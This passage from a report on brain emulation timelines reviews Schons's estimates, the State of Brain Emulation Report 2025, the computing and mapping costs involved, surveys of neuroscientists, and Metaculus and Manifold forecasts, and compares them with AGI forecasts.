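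Some supporters of activity-trained models favour combining them with models built from wiring maps. At Berkeley, Aurelia Song of Nectome described one model trained on brain scans and another built from a connectome, and argued that combining them might give more accurate emulations. Rao also lists as a benefit of the activity-trained approach that researchers could use recorded activity and behaviour to correct a wiring-based emulation. The recordings would then supply the neural properties that a map leaves out, but researchers would still need the map.

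Whether this is practical for people depends mainly on the price of a human connectome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives no overall cost for the activity-trained route, but it estimates the cost of the connectome. Scaling up Wellcome's mouse estimate gives tens of trillions of dollars, but Mineault and colleagues think a human connectome might be possible within ten years for less than $1 billion, if protein barcodes eliminate proofreading or another new method does as well.

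The lower figure follows from a chain of optimistic assumptions. It starts with an estimate that mapping a mouse brain could cost $7 million, after an initial investment of $10 million. Faster ways of reading the barcodes might cut the cost of imaging about 20-fold, to $350,000. Scaled up by volume, a human brain would then cost about $950 million. The calculation works only if barcodes work in human brains and make proofreading nearly free, and if the costs of storage and segmentation fall just as fast.

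If the map did become that cheap, there would be little reason to skip it, because it would cost less than the activity-trained human model, which the Berkeley participants put at $1–2 billion. If the map still costs trillions, a combined human model would be unaffordable, and researchers would have to rely on animal data and coarse human recordings. Mineault and colleagues suggest training models on macaques and then adjusting them with non-invasive human scans. But each point in a functional brain scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and many different models fit such data equally well.

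### Whether the result would be an emulation

The existing models trained on brain activity are simulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. Artificial connections and a single type of neuron both put a model at the "pure simulation" end of the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also describes its version of the idea as a way to build simulations.

Mitelut instead calls a model a simulator if it matches only behaviour, and an emulator if it also models the neural activity behind that behaviour. His "neural emulators" could therefore be simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. He says that emulators can work without representing the brain's mechanisms, but also that sufficiently detailed ones would contain all the components of the original. An emulator that detailed would be much closer to ordinary brain emulation, and building it would require far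 more detailed recordings than 128 parcels per brain.

An activity-trained model could in principle qualify as an emulation, because the definition lets researchers choose the level of detail. At that level, the brain's present state and inputs must be enough to determine what it does next, apart from noise. Large parcels are probably too coarse, because two brains with the same average activity in a block of 550,000 neurons could have different neurons active and go on to do different things. Single neurons are a more plausible level. If a model predicted the activity of nearly every neuron, and kept doing so after researchers silenced cells or put the animal in new situations, there would be a good case for calling it an emulation.

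No one has come close to that for a mammal. Given recording trends, it is also very unlikely that anyone could collect the necessary human data by 2031, the date implied by the workshop's seven-year estimate. A human model finished by then would have to rely on coarse or sparse recordings. It might imitate people well, but it would most likely be a simulation rather than an emulation.

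## The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 and its project lead's dates

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, is the most detailed review of the field since the 2008 roadmap. It concludes that if researchers can't record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron, they will have to build an emulation mostly from a wiring map and rules for interpreting it. The report doesn't appear to give a date for a human emulation. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, wrote in his 2026 essay that the first one could exist by the late 2040s, but that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

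### How the report was made

Schons is a physician who runs a research consultancy. He and Niccolò Zanichelli share first authorship. Their co-authors are Isaak Freeman; Philip Shiu, who built the fly model; and Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the Allen Institute. They released the report as a preprint in October 2025 and in final form in early 2026. The Fieldcrest Foundation funded the work with the Foresight Institute, which ran the 2023 and 2024 workshops.

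The team spent over a year reviewing publications, collecting data from them and interviewing experts. Schons puts the total at more than 3,500 hours of research and discussions with more than 50 researchers. The team covered worms, larval zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans, and scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten. According to the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the team used language models to search the literature, extract data and draft some sections, then checked the output.

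The report is a literature review informed by interviews, not a poll. Its acknowledgements list 39 experts, but being listed doesn't mean that an expert endorsed a date. Some, such as Andrew Payne, Logan Collins and Michael Andregg, work on methods or at companies that would benefit from an optimistic review, and Shiu owns shares in Eon. The list also includes Konrad Kording, who thinks that inferring function from data is fundamentally hard.

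The final version sets a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, distinguish cell types, and run on the timescale of neural spikes. A "whole" brain now means at least 95% of the neurons and 95% of the volume, up from 90% of the neurons in the preprint, so Shiu's fly model no longer qualifies.

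### Data as the main limit

The team's main finding is that a lack of good experimental data holds brain models back more than hardware or algorithms do. For example, Schons estimates that one 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. So a shortage of computing power can't explain why there is still no convincing digital worm.

It is less clear how fast the data are improving. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary with the same title as the website, puts the growth in data collection at roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Schons similarly writes that the data rate of neural recordings has risen 1,000-fold in 40 years, but his own examples imply faster growth. In the 1980s, electrodes sampled perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 values per second. A current recording of a million cells at 20 samples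 a second gives 20 million values per second, a 20,000-fold increase, or about twelvefold per decade.

At fivefold growth per decade, researchers would close the 700-fold gap to a whole mouse brain around 2067 and the 860,000-fold gap to a human brain around 2111. At twelvefold growth, they would do so around 2052 and 2081. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect either trend to continue that far, and they consider recording every neuron in a human brain permanently out of reach. Microscopes can image single cells in a living mouse brain only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 mm. Even on the faster trend, a human emulation in the 2040s would therefore have to rely on inference rather than a recording of every neuron.

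The project's other publications come close to giving a date for human brain emulation, but none does. The preprint suggests that real-time human emulation may be feasible "in the not-too-distant future", but the passage is about computing power. The summary predicts emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons "within the decade". It also describes a scenario in which an international coalition spends $10 billion or more on human emulation "in about a decade or more". That would put the start of a human project, not its completion, in 2036 or later.

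### Schons's three steps

In 2023 Schons thought brain emulation was absurd because Wellcome's estimate of the cost of mapping one mouse brain was so high. He changed his mind partly because of cheaper methods, which he thinks could map one for $100 million. In his essay, he estimates when three kinds of emulation might arrive and what they would cost.

| Emulation | Date | Cost | Date with his error bars | Cost with his error bars |
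|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | about $100 million | none given | none given |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 2040s | about $10 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions | late 2060s to late 2090s | hundreds of billions |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and his error bars extend only toward later dates and higher costs. The late 2040s is therefore close to the earliest date he considers reasonable. His range runs to the late 2090s, which puts its midpoint in the early 2070s, but he doesn't say how likely any part of it is.

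Each step also depends on the one before. Schons makes his mouse and human estimates conditional on success with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, but gives no probability for that success. If, for illustration, each of the three steps had a 70% chance of arriving on time given that the previous one did, the human emulation would have a 34% chance (0.7³).

The schedule has little slack. If the fly-scale emulation takes eight years, it will arrive in 2034 and leave five years for a mouse emulation in the 2030s. If the mouse emulation arrives in 2039, the human project will have about a decade. Raising money and building instruments would take up some of that decade, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect large investors to wait for the mouse emulation. Schons doubts that AI would speed up every step. If the mouse emulation takes his ten extra years, it could arrive in the late 2040s,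 when the human emulation is supposed to be ready.

Funding would also need to rise far above current levels. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts global spending on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years at roughly $0.5 billion a year, spread across many small grants. A human emulation costing $30 billion would take 60 years of spending at that rate.

Schons says explicitly that these would be generic emulations. He treats personal emulation as a further, more speculative step, so his late-2040s date doesn't apply to it.

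### Whether a fly-scale emulation by 2034 is plausible

Schons bases the estimate of three to eight years on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by technological trends. He thinks a larval zebrafish is the most likely first success. The $100 million would pay for an industrial pipeline to record and then map several fish or insects. The set of aligned zebrafish datasets begun in 2019 has cost more than $10 million, and at that price $100 million would pay for at most ten sets. Schons expects later sets to be much cheaper.

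Shiu's fly model is some reason for optimism. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of its 164 experimental predictions were correct, which is probably the source of Eon's claim of "91% behavior accuracy". A companion study used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

But emulating a complete fly would require data that nobody can yet collect. Air-filled tubes and fat in the fly's head make it hard to image the whole brain at the level of single cells. The longest recordings last about 15 hours, while a fly can live for 75 days. Nobody has yet built a model of the whole fly brain with all neurons active at their normal resting levels. The zebrafish larva is transparent and easier to record, but its brain is still developing quickly, so recordings and a wiring map made days apart may not match.

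With enough money, an emulation that predicts most of a larval zebrafish's short-term activity seems plausible by 2034, but one that also learns and behaves normally over days is much less likely.

### A human map that costs more than the emulation

Schons's estimate of $100 billion for a first human map exceeds the "tens of billions" he budgets for the whole emulation. His mouse figures are consistent, since a first map costing $200–300 million would leave most of the $1 billion mouse budget for recordings, molecular data and modelling. If a map took up the same share of the human budget, the emulation would cost roughly $330–500 billion, which is far above his estimate but within its tenfold error bar.

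Falling prices might explain part of the difference. In a footnote, Schons says that he based his cost estimates for the maps on current prices for microscopes and storage, whereas a human project would start a decade or more from now. If the price of mapping fell fivefold by then, a human map would cost $20 billion and fit the budget. Schons doesn't make this argument himself.

Using partial maps from many people might also save money, but the final version of the report requires an accurate map of the synapses even for a minimal emulation, and partial maps might not meet that standard. Unless mapping becomes much cheaper than Schons estimates, $100 billion is a better minimum cost for a human emulation than the tens of billions he gives.

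### The trend in cost per neuron

One reason to expect cheaper maps is that the cost per reconstructed neuron has long been falling. Schons calculates that mapping a mouse brain for about $1 billion would require a cost of $10 per neuron.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030. If the price was $100 in 2025, it would have to halve every nine months, but since 1986 it has halved only about every five years. At $1 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion, though the projection presumably applies only to small animals. Schons expects further fly maps to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, or about $1–2 per neuron, once software has essentially automated proofreading.

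The cost per neuron can also be misleading because neurons differ so much in size. The table shows it alongside the cost per cubic millimetre, calculated from the volumes and neuron counts that Zanichelli and colleagues give. The last row uses a price of $100–400 million for a first mouse map.

| Map | Cost per neuron | Cost per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| First worm, 1986 | $16,500 | about $2.5 billion |
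| Recent larval zebrafish | $100 | about $125 million |
| Mouse with the newer methods (not yet achieved) | $1.40–5.70 | $220,000–890,000 |

Between the worm and the zebrafish, the cost fell 165-fold per neuron but only about 20-fold per cubic millimetre. The worm's volume includes its whole body, so the fall per cubic millimetre of nervous tissue was probably larger. Even so, the mouse target requires a much bigger further fall per cubic millimetre, of 140- to 570-fold, compared with 18- to 70-fold per neuron.

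Proofreading of mouse neurons is improving quickly. In one sample of mouse hippocampus, proofreading axons was five times more efficient with a newer dataset. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a similar gain in the cortex would cut the cost of proofreading a difficult neuron's local axon from about $400 to $80. That is still eight times the $10 per neuron that Schons budgets for all stages of mapping a mouse brain, although most mouse neurons are much easier to trace.

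### How much computing a human emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two kinds of model. The simpler one uses the same kind of spiking neuron as Shiu's fly model. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own ion channels, and its synapses briefly change strength with use.

According to the project's website, emulating a mouse brain would take 5–10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 1–2 terabytes of memory, and a human brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1–3 petabytes. Schons equates this to about 20 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, with each neuron represented as simply as possible. These estimates are rough, and in one place the preprint gives only about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a mouse, 50 to 100 times fewer than the website.

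The figure for a human brain is about ten times what Sandberg and Bostrom calculated for level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and a thousandth of what they calculated for level 5, which adds the electrical state of each compartment. If the roadmap's level 5 figure is right and that much detail is necessary, an emulation would need 20 million GPUs instead of 20,000. The finding that hardware isn't the main limit therefore depends on a fairly simple model of the neuron being good enough, or on hardware continuing to improve.

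Moving data is already a bigger problem than doing the calculations. A simulated neuron that fires has to send signals to thousands of others, many of them stored on different chips. Over the past two decades, the peak speed of processors has grown about threefold every two years (about 59,000-fold in total), while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold (110-fold in total) and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold (29-fold in total). Zanichelli and colleagues think that updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond, could cut the amount of computing by a couple of orders of magnitude, but few simulation programs support this.

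Even so, hardware would probably be a small part of the cost of a simple human model. El Capitan, a supercomputer in the United States, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, more than the estimate for a human model. Machines of this class typically cost about $600 million. But the estimates cover only running a finished model. The team left out the computing needed to fit the model's parameters to data, because it varies too much to estimate. Fitting may require running the model many times, so it could easily take more computing than running the finished emulation.

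### The Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China have already run a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. They used 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum on Japan's K computer had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses and ran 578 times slower than real time. The Fudan team simulated nearly nine times as many synapses at five to nine times the speed, although the two models differ in other ways.

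The Fudan model has the right number of neurons but not a human brain's wiring. The team used an MRI scan of one of the researchers' brains to estimate how strongly regions connect. Each voxel was 3 mm across, enough to contain nearly 2 million neurons at average density. The software used the regional estimates as probabilities to choose individual connections, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 0.2 petabytes in total, so they couldn't have held the 1–3 petabytes that a fuller model needs.

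Lu and colleagues tuned the model to match brain scans of a person doing a visual task. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with the real scans across the cortex. The fit is respectable, but many different circuits could match such coarse scans equally well. The simulation shows that current computers can handle a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it gives almost no information about when anyone will know how to connect those neurons or set their parameters.

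### Biology that the dates may leave out

Schons says an emulation must include a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in the wiring due to activity. The project's minimum standard requires neither learning nor neuromodulation, so a first "human emulation" could meet it and still lack much of what Schons considers necessary. He doesn't tie his late-2040s date to either standard.

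Learning is the most serious omission. Neither of the reference models used for the computing estimates includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie memory. An emulation built that way could not form new memories, so it would not qualify even as a generic emulation under the 2008 roadmap, which requires the model to learn as humans do. Adding plasticity would require measuring how neurons change, as well as more computing. Synapses can change within minutes, and neurons' branches grow and retract over days or weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely cannot track these changes reliably.

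Neuromodulators and neuropeptides are also hard to measure. Studies have identified 500–850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them neuropeptides, but researchers have sensors for only a few of these. A fixed brain might show where the receptors are, but not how much of each peptide was present from moment to moment. Both reference models also omit glia. They leave out most gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, because electron microscopes rarely show them clearly.

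Some of these omissions may not delay an emulation, either because they have little effect on behaviour or because modellers can represent them with a few average values. But if many of them matter, technicians will have to label far more molecules in every brain they map. Researchers have imaged just over 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain, while Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. Each round of staining can show only a few proteins, so going from 20 labels to 200 could make imaging take about ten times as long. It could also make imaging about ten times more expensive, which alone would use up the tenfold margin of error in his cost estimate.

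### Inferring function from structure

The team proposes to make up for the missing recordings in mammals by learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then applying this to larger ones. Researchers would first record nearly every neuron in a worm, fish or fly, and switch neurons on and off to see what each affects. They would then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. A model trained on many such datasets would learn to predict a neuron's electrical behaviour from its shape, synapses and proteins. Modellers could then use these predictions to set the parameters of a mouse or human emulation.

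Holler and colleagues found some direct evidence that structure can predict function. They measured the strength of connections in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, so modellers could estimate the strengths of many synapses from images alone. They would still need to know how those strengths change with use and how each neuron responds to its inputs.

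No one knows whether rules learned in a fish or fly will work in a mouse. Most worm neurons don't use spikes, and a fly's brain is organized very differently from a mammal's. Researchers will probably have to test and refit the rules on mouse tissue. Aligned datasets such as MICrONS are suitable for this, but they cover only a small part of the brain.

Earlier models of rodent cortex show how inference can go wrong. The Swiss Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex before detailed wiring maps existed. Its software connected neurons whose branches came close together and then removed connections until the density of synapses was realistic. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living brain, but a model with different wiring might have behaved similarly, so the match couldn't confirm that the connections were right.

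The Allen Institute ran into a similar problem with its model of a column of mouse visual cortex, which has about 230,000 neurons. The team adjusted connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Researchers later compared the model with a different measurement, the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, and it didn't match. They had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other regions. A mouse emulation would have about 300 times as many neurons, most of them without recordings that could reveal such errors.

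Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. He thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what kind of data, and how much, a mammalian emulation needs. Until someone does those studies, the time needed to learn these rules is the largest uncertainty in his human date, and it probably explains more of his range of 20 to 50 extra years than any uncertainty about microscopes or computers.

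### The Allen Institute's "few decades"

The Allen Institute's estimate that human emulation is a few decades away comes from a May 2026 article about the report. If "a few" means two to four, the estimate spans 2046 to 2066, which includes Schons's late 2040s but ends near the start of his later range.

A communications specialist at Arkhipov's institute wrote the article, which quotes Arkhipov only on advances in measuring and mapping neurons, so its timescale is not a separate estimate by Arkhipov. Its range of three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish emulation is the same as Schons's. The article also claims that scientists now consider human emulation "a matter of when, not if", but it cites no survey. The institute was evidently willing to publish the timescale under its own name, which makes Schons's estimate slightly more credible but doesn't show what neuroscientists outside the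 project think.

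## Surveys of neuroscientists and forecasting questions

Neuroscientists in general and public forecasters expect human emulation decades later than Schons, whose estimate is the late 2040s. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked 312 neuroscientists when the first emulation of a worm, a mouse and a human would exist. The median answers were about 2045, 2065 and 2125. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for a human emulation was 2073 in October 2025. The three estimates for humans don't refer to quite the same event.

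### Who answered the survey

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed two groups of neuroscientists by email between August and October 2024. One group studied engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, or had written about electron microscopy and memory. The other had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, between 2022 and 2024. Responses came from 33 of the 273 engram specialists with working addresses (12%) and 279 of the 3,830 COSYNE researchers (7%).

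With response rates this low, the sample could be unrepresentative. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered $75 gift cards to the engram specialists and $20 gift cards to the others, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part. People's views on emulation could still have affected who finished the survey, because only 230 people did and the questions about emulation came near the end. Those who stopped after the opening questions about themselves were similar in age and education to those who finished, but nobody knows what they thought about emulation.

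The organizers had an interest in the answers. In the preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose a grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association whose board includes Kendziorra. McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains, and Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death. If these interests affected the results, they probably made them more optimistic, so they can't easily explain a median as late as 2125.

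### Whether a preserved brain keeps its memories

The survey was mainly about how brains store long-term memories. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that the structural basis of these memories is primarily "lasting changes in neuronal connectivity and ensembles of synaptic strengths", rather than molecular or subcellular details. But only 45.6% agreed that someone could in theory read a specific memory, such as a password, from a complete static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

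A majority also thought that reading out a memory would require the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This is in slight tension with the 70.5%, but the two views are compatible if a synapse's strength depends on molecules that can't be inferred from its shape. In that case, an ordinary electron-microscope map would not be enough for a personal emulation.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method that Robert McIntyre of Nectome helped to develop. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals and store it at a very low temperature. Respondents had to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly. Their median probabilities were:

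- 41% that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories;
- 40% that someone could in theory build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain", using activity recordings only from other members of the species;
- 62% for the same emulation if researchers had also recorded that individual's brain cells.

The 40% is more relevant to humans than the 62%, because nobody expects to record a whole human brain cell by cell. The first two figures are oddly close, since decoding one memory should be far easier than reproducing all of them. The species recordings in the second question may have narrowed the gap somewhat. Respondents may also have thought that structure stores either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

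The answers to the first question support that reading, because they clustered around 10% and 75%, with the median of 41% between the two clusters. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. The correlation between a person's estimate and their guess at other people's was 0.76.

Engram specialists gave a lower median than COSYNE researchers for decoding memories, 30% against 50%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10), given how few specialists replied. Timing might also have contributed, since the specialists' survey closed on 20 September 2024 and the COSYNE invitations went out on 3 October, the day after the fly connectome and Shiu's fly model appeared in *Nature*. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that the fly model may have made respondents more optimistic about what can be learned from structure. Self-rated expertise in memory, preservation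 or neural modelling made no significant difference to the estimates, though older respondents gave somewhat lower ones. These comparisons all concern decoding memories, so they don't show whether specialists would also have given later dates for emulation.

### The survey's dates

Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that "there will have existed a whole brain emulation of at least one member" of each species. The table shows the median answers.

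| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are imprecise because respondents had to round to one of eleven years or choose "never", and the available years jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137, and 2200 could mean any year after 2175. The table shows how uncertain a typical respondent was, which may be much less than the disagreement between respondents. About 10% of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

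The definition required an emulation to copy the brain's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour "would be indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". For a human, that is much closer to a personal emulation than to the generic one for which Schons gives a date.

The later dates also conflict with the respondents' own probabilities. The median respondent gave a 40–62% chance that such an emulation is possible even in theory, yet was 90% confident that a human one would exist by 2200. Medians from different questions may reflect different people, and some respondents may have expected future scientists to use other kinds of data. But many probably assumed that emulation is possible when they gave their dates. If everyone did, the chance of a human emulation would be 20–31% by 2125 and 36–56% by 2200. Sandberg's 2064 date needs the same kind of correction.

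Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues call their questions "strange and speculative" and say the answers don't establish a scientific consensus on how brains store memories. They haven't yet analysed the hundreds of written comments, in which some respondents complained that "emulation" was ambiguous. Even so, they think a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075 is high enough to start examining the ethics now.

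### Forecasts on Metaculus

The median of 2073 comes from 173 forecasts on the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). The table shows this question and other Metaculus questions about emulation and mapping.

| Question | Forecasters | Value in October 2025 | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full emulation of a human brain | 173 | November 2073 | March 2073 (September 2025) |
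| Emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | 434 | 1% | 1.3% (September 2025) |
| A public "exascale" connectome by June 2031 | 27 | 58% | 59% (December 2024) |
| Worm uploaded before 2030 | 115 | 33% | 30% (October 2024) |
| Worm model that reproduces all of the animal's behaviour with 90% accuracy | 10 | 2063 | 2060 (September 2025) |

The Metaculus forecast for human brain emulation ranges from January 2042 to 2207. Such ranges normally cover the middle half of the combined forecast, so forecasters saw about a 25% chance by 2042, whereas the median neuroscientist surveyed saw a 10% chance by 2075.

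Much of this difference probably comes from expectations about AI. Forecasters thought emulation was very unlikely to come before other human-level AI, so nearly all of their 25% must be for emulation after such AI, presumably with its help. They disagreed about how soon it would follow. On a separate Metaculus question, the median chance of mind uploading within five years of AGI was 1.5% in December 2024, with a range of 0.1% to 30%.

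Under the criteria in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, the 1% question resolves yes only if someone creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human" by directly simulating a connectome before any other digital system matches people in most core cognitive abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous. A model trained on brain activity would not count, but a generic emulation apparently would, since the criteria don't mention a particular person's memories.

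There is no good forecast for a mouse connectome. By October 2025, only five people had answered a Metaculus question about milestones in mapping a mouse brain. The exascale question is a rough substitute. If "exascale" means an exabyte of images, the target is about twice Wellcome's estimate of the data for a whole mouse brain, but a project using E11 Bio's barcodes at full resolution could collect that much from less than a third of a brain. A 58% chance by June 2031 also looks high, given that BRAIN CONNECTS doesn't expect to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map until 2033.

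Metaculus's exascale forecast was 59% in December 2024. Over the next ten months, researchers published LICONN and the MICrONS papers and Google released PATHFINDER, yet the forecast fell by one point and the number of forecasters stayed at 27. Probably few of them came back to update, though they may have decided that the new methods made no difference. Forecasters have little incentive to update on such distant questions, and Metaculus isn't scheduled to resolve the human emulation question until 2300.

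Forecasts on the two worm questions depended heavily on the wording. Metaculus forecasters gave about a one-in-three chance that someone would upload a worm before 2030 "to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists", but a handful of them expected a model of its full behaviour only around 2060. The first forecast is probably too high. Most of the survey's respondents were COSYNE researchers, the sort of people who would have to be satisfied, and their median estimate of the chance of a worm emulation by 2035 was only 10%.

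Forecasters are even less certain about price. In June 2026, the median forecast of 41 people on Metaculus was that an hour of a human emulation's subjective time would cost about $5,300, with a range of $90 to $236,000. Schons estimates that a simple human model would need 20,000 GPUs, which puts the median at about 27 cents per GPU-hour.

### Play-money markets

Prices on Manifold, where people bet play money, imply still earlier dates. In February 2026, traders gave a 74% chance of a human upload before 2075. An upload would count only if a group of published scientists signed a statement that a person's memories, personality and sense of identity were running on a machine. Another market put the chance before 2040 at 10%. It requires a scan of at least 90% of a brain's synapses, neurons and glia, and an upload that preserves memory and personality. Both markets therefore concern personal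 emulation.

These prices deserve very little weight. So few people trade in such markets that one enthusiast can move the price a long way, and nobody will learn for decades whether the bets were right. In a third market, Manifold traders gave a 38% chance of an upload before 2053 if no AGI exists by then. A comment there by Daniel Eth, who has published research on the prospects of emulation, is more informative than the prices. He wrote that he used to be much more optimistic about emulation arriving before AGI.

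### Why specialists give earlier dates

The survey and Schons probably differ because most neuroscientists don't know about the new mapping methods. The survey closed in October 2024, before Google released PATHFINDER and E11 Bio published its barcoding results. A respondent who knew only Wellcome's cost estimate had good reason to expect a human emulation in the next century.

But this can't explain the answers about the worm, because its wiring is already mapped and cheaper mapping would barely help. The median respondent didn't expect a worm emulation until 2045, while Schons expects an emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish, which have hundreds of times as many neurons, between 2029 and 2034. So neuroscientists must either be more doubtful than Schons that anyone can work out how neurons behave, or have a higher standard for success.

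The standard used probably explains much of the difference between the estimates. The survey required behaviour indistinguishable from the original animal's, whereas the minimum standard of Zanichelli and colleagues doesn't require a model to learn. A fly model could therefore meet the minimum standard but clearly fail the survey's. Asking about the same event in more than one way would help to separate the effects of wording from real disagreement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an AI survey that asked both for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached and for the probability of reaching it by fixed dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked only for years.

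Funding matters more for the step from mouse to human. The survey's medians put 60 years between the two, compared with 10 to 20 in Schons's optimistic schedule. Respondents had to estimate when an emulation would exist, allowing for the possibility that nobody would pay for one, whereas Schons and the workshop participants mostly assumed that it would be funded. A respondent who accepted Schons's schedule of roughly 22 years from 2026 to a human emulation, but expected serious funding to start only in 2060, would answer about 2082. Late funding could therefore explain several decades of the difference, but an answer of 2125 would also require some doubt about the science.

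Selection pushes specialists the other way, toward earlier dates, since few people spend a career on emulation if they expect it in 2125. They may still be right, as they may have joined the field because they understood the evidence better. But a change of mind like Eth's is more informative than another optimistic estimate.

Each group is also better at judging some parts of the problem than others. People who build microscopes and tracing software know best what a map will cost, so their recent estimates should count for more than the 2024 survey on that question. They have no special knowledge of whether a map contains a person's memories. Engram specialists do, but too few of them answered to tell us much about their views. COSYNE researchers can judge well how hard it is to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and their doubts about this are the best reason to think that Schons's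 dates are too early. Forecasters may be better than the other groups at allowing for delays, funding and progress in AI, but the Metaculus forecasts on emulation are too few and too rarely updated to show it.

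## How the emulation dates compare with AGI forecasts

Most forecasts put AGI before human brain emulation, though a few workshop estimates put emulation first. The gap between the two varies. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is about 15 years after the Metaculus date for the first general AI system, but close to the latest median AGI date from an expert panel. The neuroscientists' median of 2125 for emulation is more than 80 years after the AGI date that AI researchers gave in the same year.

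### What the AGI forecasts predict

The longest series of AGI forecasts comes from surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. The survey's version of AGI is "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, not when people would adopt it, and assumed that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

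The next round moved the 50% date to 2042. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, but the organizers didn't publish the results until September 2026. The 2042 date is therefore best compared with the emulation estimates from 2024. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. The organizers also think they reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, which seems likely, the survey's date is too late to represent the whole field.

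The slowest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster 2047. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median panellist put the chance of that at 80%.

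Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026 about 1,900 of them put the "first general AI system" at October 2032, and a similar number put "weakly general AI" at August 2028. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, a milestone that should come before AGI. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

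| Forecast | Made | What counts as success | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Same | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
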